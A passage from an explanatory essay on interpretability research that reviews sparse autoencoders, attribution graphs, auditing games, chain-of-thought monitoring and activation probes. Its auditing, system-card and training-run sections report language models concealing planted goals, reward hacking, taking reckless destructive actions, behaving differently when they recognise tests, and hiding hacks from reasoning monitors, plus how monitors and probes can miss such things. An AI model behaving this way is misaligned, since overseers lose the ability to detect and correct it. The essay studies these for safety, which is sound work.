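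No model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old by then. People scored around 80% on all of the models when the examples were photographs, although the models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. With synthetic images, people tended to do worse on the more accurate models. That decline is weaker evidence, because researchers had developed feature visualization largely on InceptionV1 and may have tuned it to that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each model but couldn't revisit every choice.

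The experiment tested single neurons, so Olah's graph could still be right if stronger models store clear concepts as directions spread over many neurons, which this test would miss. Colin and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders (explained below) to extract directions from six more recent vision models. They also replaced the flawed task with two others. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to appear, and in the other, they described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 participants.

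| Model | Training | Score for locating features |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 |

A score of 50 corresponds to chance. The four models at the bottom are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. All four had less interpretable features than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labels. Neither the locating scores nor the descriptions correlated significantly with how well the models classified images or divided them into objects. With only six models, the experiment could easily miss a moderate correlation, but the estimates for classification were negative, the opposite of what one would expect from the graph. Interpretability did correlate with whether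 a feature responded to a small, well-defined part of the image.

The comparison between ViT-S and ViT-B is a little more encouraging for Olah, because ViT-B, the larger model, scored better on locating features. But this is only one pair of models, and people's descriptions fitted the features of both about equally well.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that are useful but hard for people to understand. If so, these models might already be past the peak of Olah's graph, beyond which he expected concepts to become alien. The experiment does not establish this, and accepting this explanation would make the graph very hard to refute, because any model that was less interpretable than expected could be counted as past the peak.

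Some evidence in the other direction comes from models designed for interpretability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that all four of its measures of interpretability improved as the models used more computing power, and it extends the trend to a model with 8 billion weights. However, Olah's prediction was about what happens to ordinary models as they improve.

For vision models, the evidence so far contradicts the claim that more capable models are easier to interpret. Nobody has properly tested the other half of the graph, where interpretability is predicted to fall as models surpass human level.

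### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

*Zoom In* claimed that features correspond to directions, and proposed that superposition was why so many neurons had several meanings. In 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* studied superposition in very small networks whose features the researchers already knew. It found that a network with fewer neurons than features can ignore a feature, give it a neuron of its own, or mix it with others. But this did not show how to separate the features in a real network.

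A sparse autoencoder attempts to do so. It is a second, much simpler network that takes the activations **x** of one layer and rewrites them as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

**x̂** = *z*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>**d**<sub>m</sub>

Each **d** is a direction of length 1, and each *z* is the strength of that direction on the current input, which cannot be negative. (The formula leaves out a constant.) The dictionary has many more entries than the layer has neurons, often 32 times as many. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that calculate the strengths, to minimize this loss:

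‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that encourages most of the strengths to be zero. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features, with "cat" in the direction (1, 0), "fox" in the direction (0, 1) and "car" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A car with a strength of 5 produces the activations (3, 4). Someone reading the neurons separately would see a cat and a fox. A dictionary containing all three directions can reproduce (3, 4) exactly as either 3 × cat + 4 × fox or 5 × car. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the cat and fox and 0.5 for the car, so training favours the car.

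Many newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few strengths, for example the top 64. Researchers call this TopK.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the method's early successes. In 2023, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to small language models and found directions for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained dictionaries with millions of entries on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. This was a big advance on 2020, when Olah and colleagues had no general way to separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron.

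### What the dictionaries leave out

If features are the fundamental units of a network, a good dictionary should account for nearly all of a layer's activity. It doesn't, and making it bigger may not be enough. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes a formula that researchers fitted to dictionaries for a GPT-4-series model:

*L*(*n*, *k*) = *A*(*k*) *n*<sup>−α(*k*)</sup> + *B*(*k*)

Here *L* is the reconstruction error, *n* is the size of the dictionary and *k* is the number of entries active at once. As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but *B*(*k*) stays the same. It represents activity that no dictionary, however large, can capture with *k* active entries.

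The usual score can also make the remaining error look much smaller than it is. Many language models have a few enormous activations, which can put over 99% of a layer's variance along a single direction. If 99.9% of the variance lies along that direction, a dictionary that captures it perfectly and nothing else still scores 99.9%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a dictionary for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced this error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

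A low error wouldn't prove that the dictionary contains the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder a dictionary of exactly the right size. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed almost all the rare ones. This is worrying for safety because a dangerous feature might well be rare.

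The same researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models, but fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values or kept them close to random starting values. These autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones on standard tests. For example, they scored 0.87 on a test of whether a description of a feature predicts when it is active, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. The result is a little less damaging than it sounds, because the directions in one of the random versions could still move by up to 37 degrees during training, which left room to learn something. But a good score on these tests doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

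Vision models have similar problems. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the standard measures of a vision autoencoder's interpretability do not correlate with one another.

### Different features from the same model

The simplest test of whether a dictionary lists a model's real features is to train a second dictionary from a different random start and compare the two. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries, each with about 131,000, and counted a pair as shared if the directions were similar enough. Only 30% were shared, and many of the features found in just one dictionary had good explanations, so each run had missed features that a person would find meaningful.

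More training data helps sparse autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The reconstruction error was already close to its final level at 5 million tokens, so a researcher who looked only at the error would have stopped training far too early.

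Instability would matter less if it affected only unimportant features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

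Delisle and Tan also studied GPT-2, and their findings are compatible with this despite an apparent contradiction. They ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became when they removed each one. Across all features, the more important ones were slightly more likely to reappear in another run. The pattern reversed only at the very top of the ranking, where 47 of the 50 most important features failed to reappear, compared with about 27 of a random 50.

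The reversal at the top comes largely from the dominant direction. Suppose a layer's activations are (10, 0). A dictionary can rebuild them as 10 × (1, 0), or as 6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6), where the second coordinates cancel. Nothing in TopK favors the first version, so different runs learn different combinations. Removing one of the two slanted directions then does a lot of damage, because nothing cancels the other's second coordinate. The removed direction therefore looks important, even though another run might not contain it.

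When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features reappeared in the affected models. This improvement suggests that some of the instability is a fixable fault in the method. Across the whole dictionary, however, still only 44% to 68% of features reappeared.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for much of what remains. The unstable features from different runs differ individually but together cover much the same region of the space. Similarly, two people could describe positions on the same map using different pairs of directions, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east. If a model stores some information this way, no single direction in that region is more fundamental than another.

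The evidence supports, with limits, the claim that features correspond to directions. Researchers can find many meaningful directions, including some that reappear almost every time. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that a network has one definite list of features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, which seems right for now.

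### Circuits in language models

The circuits of 2020 connected neurons in an image classifier. In 2025, Anthropic applied the idea to its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, made of sparse features similar to those found by dictionary learning. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the features that mattered and their connections as an attribution graph.

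When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features related to capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also showed a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin. To test the explanation, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step, at least in part, and didn't only recall that Dallas goes with Austin.

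The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the explanations covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. This was much more than anyone could do for a language model in 2020, but an inspector would learn little about the remaining prompts.

An attribution graph also explains less than the curve circuit did, because the curve circuit's weights apply to every possible image. The Dallas graph describes one prompt, and a question about another city might use different features. The graph shares this limitation with saliency maps, although it shows far more of the computation. The substitute may also work differently from the original model, which makes the experiment with California especially important.

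Sparse features also give researchers many more parts to consider. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses dictionaries with 425,984 entries in total for Gemma-2-2B, a small model by current standards. For a single example, about 10,700 to 31,100 of these entries receive a nonzero contribution score. Researchers have to discard nearly all of them to make a readable diagram, and they might discard something important.

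So the evidence supports the claim that features form understandable circuits in language models, but only for particular behaviours and some prompts.

### Do different models learn the same things?

Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universality anecdotal. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They ran the same inputs through pairs of independently trained models and looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which are neurons that are each other's closest match based on how closely their activations rise and fall together. The language models came from four families and had up to 30 billion weights, and the vision models had up to 5 billion. Untrained networks had hardly any such matches, so the matches must come from training.

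The number of shared neurons, *R*, grows with the total number of neurons, *N*, according to

*R* = *cN*<sup>α</sup>

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α is less than 1, larger models have more shared neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a fiftyfold increase. If α is 0.6, the number of shared neurons grows only about tenfold over that range, so their share falls to roughly a fifth of what it was.

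The shared neurons also become more selective in larger models. One neuron in a model with 6.9 billion weights responded so specifically to JavaScript that the researchers could use it to pick JavaScript out of a mixed collection of code almost perfectly. The other neurons did not improve in the same way. In a family of vision models, an AI judge decided whether the images that most activated each neuron had a single feature in common. In larger models, the judge found such a feature more often for the shared neurons and less often for the rest.

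This partly supports Olah's theory about capability, since some concepts do become clearer with scale. But he expected more capacity to reduce the confusion between concepts, and the number of neurons with mixed meanings grows faster than the number with clear ones. Dravid and colleagues suggest this happens because a larger model dedicates neurons to its most useful features but also learns many rarer features, which it stores in superposition. Different models can mix the rarer features in different ways, which would make those neurons hard to match across models.

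The evidence supports universality for some features, across a much wider range of models than in 2020. A "periodic table" of shared neurons could be useful, but it would cover a smaller share of larger models. The claim about circuits remains untested at this scale. Dravid and colleagues compared when neurons are active, not the weights that connect them. Two models could both have a JavaScript neuron but recognize JavaScript in quite different ways.

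## Have the uses hoped for in 2019 come about?

Interpretability could make AI safer even if nobody compiles a definite list of a model's features. According to Hubinger, Olah hoped people would use it to audit models, correct their reasoning, learn from them and design them deliberately. Of these uses, auditing has come furthest. Anthropic now examines the internals of its models before releasing them, and researchers have tried auditing tools on hundreds of models with planted faults. In most of those trials, tools that examine a model's internals did no better than clever questioning.

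### The auditing game with a language model

In the auditing game that the Clarity team described in 2019, the altered network was an image classifier that did nothing to hide the change. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues played a harder version in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the goal of pleasing reward models, the programs that score its answers during training. To do this, they trained it on invented documents about supposed flaws in those programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws from the documents that it had not been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a few habits. The researchers then trained it to conceal the goal.

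Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal, and searches of the training data.

This is good evidence that an audit can uncover a goal a language model is concealing. It is less clear how much interpretability contributed, because the winning teams could search documents that described the flaws outright. An auditor with that kind of access might succeed without examining the model's activations.

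### Do internal tools beat asking questions?

One model is too few to compare tools on, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 for *AuditBench*. They gave each version of a language model with 70 billion weights one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56.

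An AI agent audited the model. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers usually gave it one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many fragments of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
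| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools put the model in unusual situations, where its training to keep quiet may not apply, rather than looking inside it. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When one of these tools made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. It rarely did so with chat alone, and none of the tools that look inside the model helped.

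The tools worked this well only because a second AI system wrote a large and varied set of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

Internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the weaker method of concealment. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average. The honesty tool did the most harm because it often led models to admit to misconduct they had no tendency towards, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

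Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case. The agent recognized a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with either of two prompting tools. In another case, the sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contests in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Some of these failures are therefore the agent's, and a more capable agent or a human expert might get more out of the same tools.

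Questioning might also have an unfair advantage, because a model can reveal its secret in words. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and others learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts. An AI auditor saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

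Asking the models for explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanations were correct. When they were missing or false, the best internal tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools were based on gradients, like the simple attribution method for the three-pixel network. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, to see which words the model would predict from them. Most of the tools that didn't help seemed to show which facts the model had read rather than which ones determined its answer.

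Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible auditor with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already knows. If it reveals 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the square root is 0.1, so the tool can't raise accuracy by more than ten percentage points. If the model has already fully explained its rule, the tool reveals nothing new and can't raise accuracy. A fair test of an internal tool therefore needs a model whose own explanation doesn't fully reveal its rule.

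Planting a behaviour can also damage a model, which complicates the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that they were worse at chat than the original model and that their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. They retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing the rule. This is only a correlation, reported for one of the nine tools they ran, but it means that some of the poor results may come from the test models and not from the tools.

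Questioning a model also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Tools that find planted faults may miss real ones, which arise on their own. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours that language models showed on ordinary prompts, mostly from real conversations.

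In one of them, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a computer script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down, and adds the second number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" caused the error, which occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers' AI investigator changed them to "a" and "b".

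Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI system the original conversation and a proposed edit like this one, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. An explanation that captures the real cause should make this easier to predict. They tested explanations from sparse autoencoders and from two newer tools that describe activations in ordinary English. None of the three led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

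The tools did influence the predictor. They sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorized, but misled the predictor often enough to cancel the benefit. Their output usually included both what the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but hardly ever a connection between the two. For one of the English-language tools, the output explicitly included the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

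In this test, the tools could read activations but not change them, because a predictor that could intervene might run the experiment instead of predicting its result. This restriction was reasonable, but it excluded interventions like the one that made the Dallas example convincing.

More effort on the same tools doesn't seem to be enough. Zhong and colleagues had an automated system run 78 experiments in search of something better than gradients, and it found only modest gains. Karvonen and colleagues left Claude Fable 5 trying to improve the prompts and settings for their tools overnight, with no benefit. They had more success training models to predict the effects of edits on the models' own behaviour. The models got substantially better at this, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't practised on.

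### Interpretability before release

Anthropic nevertheless uses interpretability tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with each major model. Its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Behavioural tests can reveal such actions, but the interpretability analyses also indicated that the model was aware, while acting, that it was doing something it shouldn't. This matters because a model that misunderstands a rule needs a different remedy from one that understands the rule and breaks it.

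The analysts also looked for signs that the model recognized, without saying so, that it was being tested or graded. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test resembles, in milder form, the robot that goes to corner A until its developers stop watching. The card reports that awareness of being graded grew during training and was lower in settings that resembled ordinary use. The analysts also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, which is more informative than only reading them. Even so, the card's conclusions about alignment are based primarily on behaviour.

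By November, Anthropic was measuring awareness of tests on a larger scale. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. The judge gave 43% of the transcripts a score of 6 or more, which meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The share for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected that the card gave little or no idea of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

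The objection is strong. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, and 43% is a large share of the transcripts. The score also depends on a judgement about cause and effect, and the tools in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment were very poor at establishing cause and effect. Anthropic may have better tools, but the figure would be more convincing alongside an experiment that removed the model's awareness of being tested and counted how many of its choices changed.

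The main obstacle to auditing is that nobody has shown that interpretability tools would reliably catch a serious fault that questioning the model had missed. Lack of use is a smaller problem, since at least one leading developer already uses such tools before release and publishes some of the results. A rule requiring every company to run the same analyses would not solve the main problem.

### Reasoning written in plain words

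Olah proposed giving models feedback on their reasoning, and assumed that people would have to extract that reasoning from activations. It is now much easier to see, because developers train many language models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

None of the early interpretability researchers foresaw the kind of transparency that a chain of thought provides. Taylor and colleagues came close in 2016 when they proposed that a system write reports for its overseer, but a chain of thought differs from those reports because the model uses it to reach the answer.

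That difference is the main reason to trust it. A person can give any account of how they know that 7 × 8 is 56, but someone who needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers has to write down the real steps. Shah and Farquhar (2026) make this argument in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, on behalf of Google DeepMind's main team for AGI safety. (Rohin Shah is the researcher who predicted in 2019 that models would become more interpretable.) Models' accounts of their reasoning are often misleading on easy tasks, where the models don't need to write anything down, but on hard tasks the important steps should be in the text. People may still not be able to understand that text, though so far models mostly reason in ordinary language because they learned to write from people.

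Reading a model's written reasoning has already proved useful. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to check the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, for reward hacking in programming tasks, such as passing the tests without solving the problem. This can catch far more reward hacking than monitoring only the stronger model's actions and outputs. It requires no sparse autoencoder, and the overseer can be less capable than the model it monitors. Christiano had thought this difference in capability would be a serious obstacle for transparency.

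### A penalty in the wrong place

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warned in 2018 that training a model on how its reasoning looks might teach it to fool the people who inspect it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally did something close to this, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning.

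Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

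These figures look worse when combined. If a batch of tasks originally produced 100 hacks, about 11 of them would be silent. With a 26% increase in hacks, the same batch would produce 126, about 46 of them silent. Someone who read only the reasoning would see far fewer suspicious words and might conclude that the model had improved.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused the additional hacking, since models often find more shortcuts as training goes on.

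The result fits the 2018 warning well. Penalizing the wok classifier's visible reliance on noodles might spread that reliance over many neurons, and when Google penalized Gemini's visible talk of shortcuts, the shortcuts remained. Neither outcome requires any intention to deceive. The warning was about displays of a network's internals, so the Gemini run confirms it only by analogy, but there is no obvious reason to expect internals to be safer to train on.

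Written reasoning may also become less useful without any such accident. Anthropic described Mythos 5's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody noticed when Google released it because the relevant test didn't exist yet. Some new model designs would do more of their reasoning in activations, with no text to read. Shah and Farquhar say that preparing for models like these is a key goal of their interpretability work.

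Olah's proposal faces a gap in knowledge, because nobody has a reliable way to correct a model's reasoning without teaching it to hide the part people object to. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward is a useful precaution, and Google cites the accident as an example of why it follows this policy. When a developer fails to take this precaution, by choice or by mistake, the problem is a failure to apply what is already known.

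### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from microscope AI (extracting knowledge from a model's internals), but there is now an example from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the activations of DeepMind's chess program for ideas that strong human players might not have.

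The researchers looked for directions that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero chooses from the ones it rejects. Many of these directions would be useless to a person, so they kept only those that passed two checks. The idea a direction represented had to be teachable, meaning another program played better after training on examples of it. It also had to be new, meaning it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

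They then turned the surviving ideas into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. The players tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

Four players are a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Chess also makes the task unusually easy, because AlphaZero is so much stronger than any human that its moves can be treated as the correct answers. Still, the study did what Olah had imagined, and it's hard to see how the grandmasters could have got these particular puzzles without somebody looking inside the program. The researchers never had to put the ideas into words, because the players learned them from examples.

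A large part of the obstacle here seems to be that few people have tried to extend the existing method, which works at least for games. Demand is probably low because people can get explanations of much of what a language model has learned by asking it, and because companies would rather sell models that do tasks than models that teach. Lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle outside games, where nobody has a reliable way to check whether an unfamiliar idea is good.

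### Designing models on purpose

There is a little evidence that understanding a network's internals has changed how people build models. One clear case comes from vision transformers, which divide a picture into small patches and keep a list of activations for each patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that some large models had a few patches with enormous activations, mostly in plain areas such as sky. The models were apparently using these patches to store information about the whole picture instead of the patches' own contents. When the researchers gave the models a few extra slots that belonged to no patch, the enormous activations disappeared from the patches. DINOv3, one of the vision models in Colin and colleagues' study, has such slots.

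This is much like Olah's example of InceptionV1's detectors for three-dimensional shape. Someone identified what a network was computing and changed its design to make that computation easier. But the change was a small repair to a design that people had found by other methods.

Changes to training more often begin with behaviour. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card of September 2026, quotes the company's account of one such change. After the model showed some unwanted habits, such as guessing passwords, Anthropic checked all the simulated computer tasks it had used in training. Around half rewarded some form of hacking or at least left an opportunity for it, and the company temporarily removed those tasks from future runs. People could find this problem by inspecting the tasks instead of the model.

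DeepMind's interpretability team has built AI agents that report how a training technique has changed a model. Shah and Farquhar say that several alignment projects have already used these agents. This resembles the "model diffing" that the Clarity team wanted, but the agents, as they describe them, report changes in behaviour, whereas Clarity had hoped to compare the concepts inside two models.

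The main obstacle to deliberate design is missing knowledge, since nobody can yet work out in advance what the parts of a large model should compute. Olah's worry about incentives also still applies, because a company has little commercial reason to wait for an explanation as long as trial and error produces better models every few months.

### From dictionaries to probes

Google DeepMind's experience is perhaps the best guide to what has been useful in practice. In August 2024 its language model interpretability team was concentrating on sparse autoencoders. Shah and Farquhar report that the team tried them on various practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. The team still released a new set of sparse autoencoders for outside researchers, so it hasn't given up on the method.

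The team now takes what it calls a pragmatic approach. Researchers start with a problem somebody needs to solve and measure progress on a proxy task, using whatever method works. Some investigate suspicious incidents. In one, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the team traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Auditors who looked only at the behaviour might have mistaken it for a sign of a dangerous drive.

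The team's clearest practical success is with probes, which are far simpler than sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To make one, researchers collect examples of two kinds, such as requests for help with a cyberattack and harmless questions about computers. They run both through the model, record the activations **h** at some layer, and find the weights **w** and the constant *b* that best separate the two groups. In its most common form, the probe gives a new request the probability

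*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(**w** · **h** + *b*)</sup>)

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and training gives the weights 0.5 and −0.2 and the constant −1. A request that produces the activations (3, 1) gets 1.5 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.3, which is a probability of about 57%. One that produces (1, 2) gets 0.5 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.9, or about 29%. A company might send any request above 50% for a closer check. The model has already calculated the activations to answer the request, so calculating the probability takes very little extra computation.

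A probe applies the idea that features correspond to directions, since **w** is a direction. But it avoids the hardest part of the work that followed *Zoom In*, which is finding the directions a model uses with a sparse autoencoder and then working out what they mean. The person who trains a probe already knows what to look for and only needs a direction that detects it. That direction may not be the model's own representation of a cyberattack, and it may respond to something that often accompanies one, as Dietterich's insect classifier responded to bubbles. This is acceptable for catching misuse as long as the probe keeps working on new requests.

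DeepMind's team helped build probes into the safeguards that protect Google's production models against misuse. Anthropic also uses probes. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, they screen for dangerous requests about hacking and pass suspicious ones to more thorough classifiers, which can switch the conversation to a less capable model.

The remaining obstacle with probes for misuse is largely getting developers to use them. Shah and Farquhar describe installing them as quite a complex change because they affect many parts of the company's systems, and a smaller developer might not bother. This is an ordinary engineering problem that money or regulation could help with.

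Probes for deception are harder to test. A company can easily collect requests for help with a cyberattack, but not cases in which a model was certainly deceiving people in pursuit of its own goals. Without such cases, it can't tell whether a probe detects deception or only something that looks like it. Shah and Farquhar write that building an evaluation able to withstand deceptive alignment would be hugely important but seems very intractable.

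## Has the gap been closed or shown to be wider?

Two assessments of interpretability published in 2025 reached very different conclusions. In April, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent results made him feel researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". Amodei runs Anthropic and was a lead author of *Concrete Problems*, which had given the subject one line. In May, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. All three were judging much the same research, so they disagree partly about what it would take to close the gap.

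### Existence, reliability and pace

The weakest standard for closing the gap is that methods now exist for what the early agendas asked. A stricter one is that these methods are reliable enough to certify that a model is safe. The last is that they keep up with the models companies are building.

Sparse autoencoders meet the existence standard, at least for the agendas' more modest requests. *Concrete Problems* asked how anyone could understand what complicated systems are doing, and in 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions in a network. Anthropic has since found more than 30 million features in one language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. (Taylor and colleagues wanted something harder, a way to oversee a system that manipulates its overseers, and nobody has shown that they can do that.)

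Showing that a tool is reliable requires much more evidence. Suppose an auditing tool finds all 30 of the faults that researchers plant in 30 models. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that the tool misses fewer than about 9.5% of such faults, because a tool that missed 9.5% would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.905<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.05). To get the limit below 1%, the tool would have to find 299 faults in a row, and the limit would still apply only to faults like the planted ones. No tool in *AuditBench* came close to a perfect score.

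Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so finding 30 million features would cover at most 3% of them. Suppose the number of features researchers can find triples every year while the number in the newest model quadruples. After two years, they would have found nine times as many features, but their share of the total would have fallen to 1.7% (270 million out of 16 billion). These growth rates are invented, but they show how someone could truthfully report rapid progress while the gap widened.

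### Amodei's case that the gap is closing

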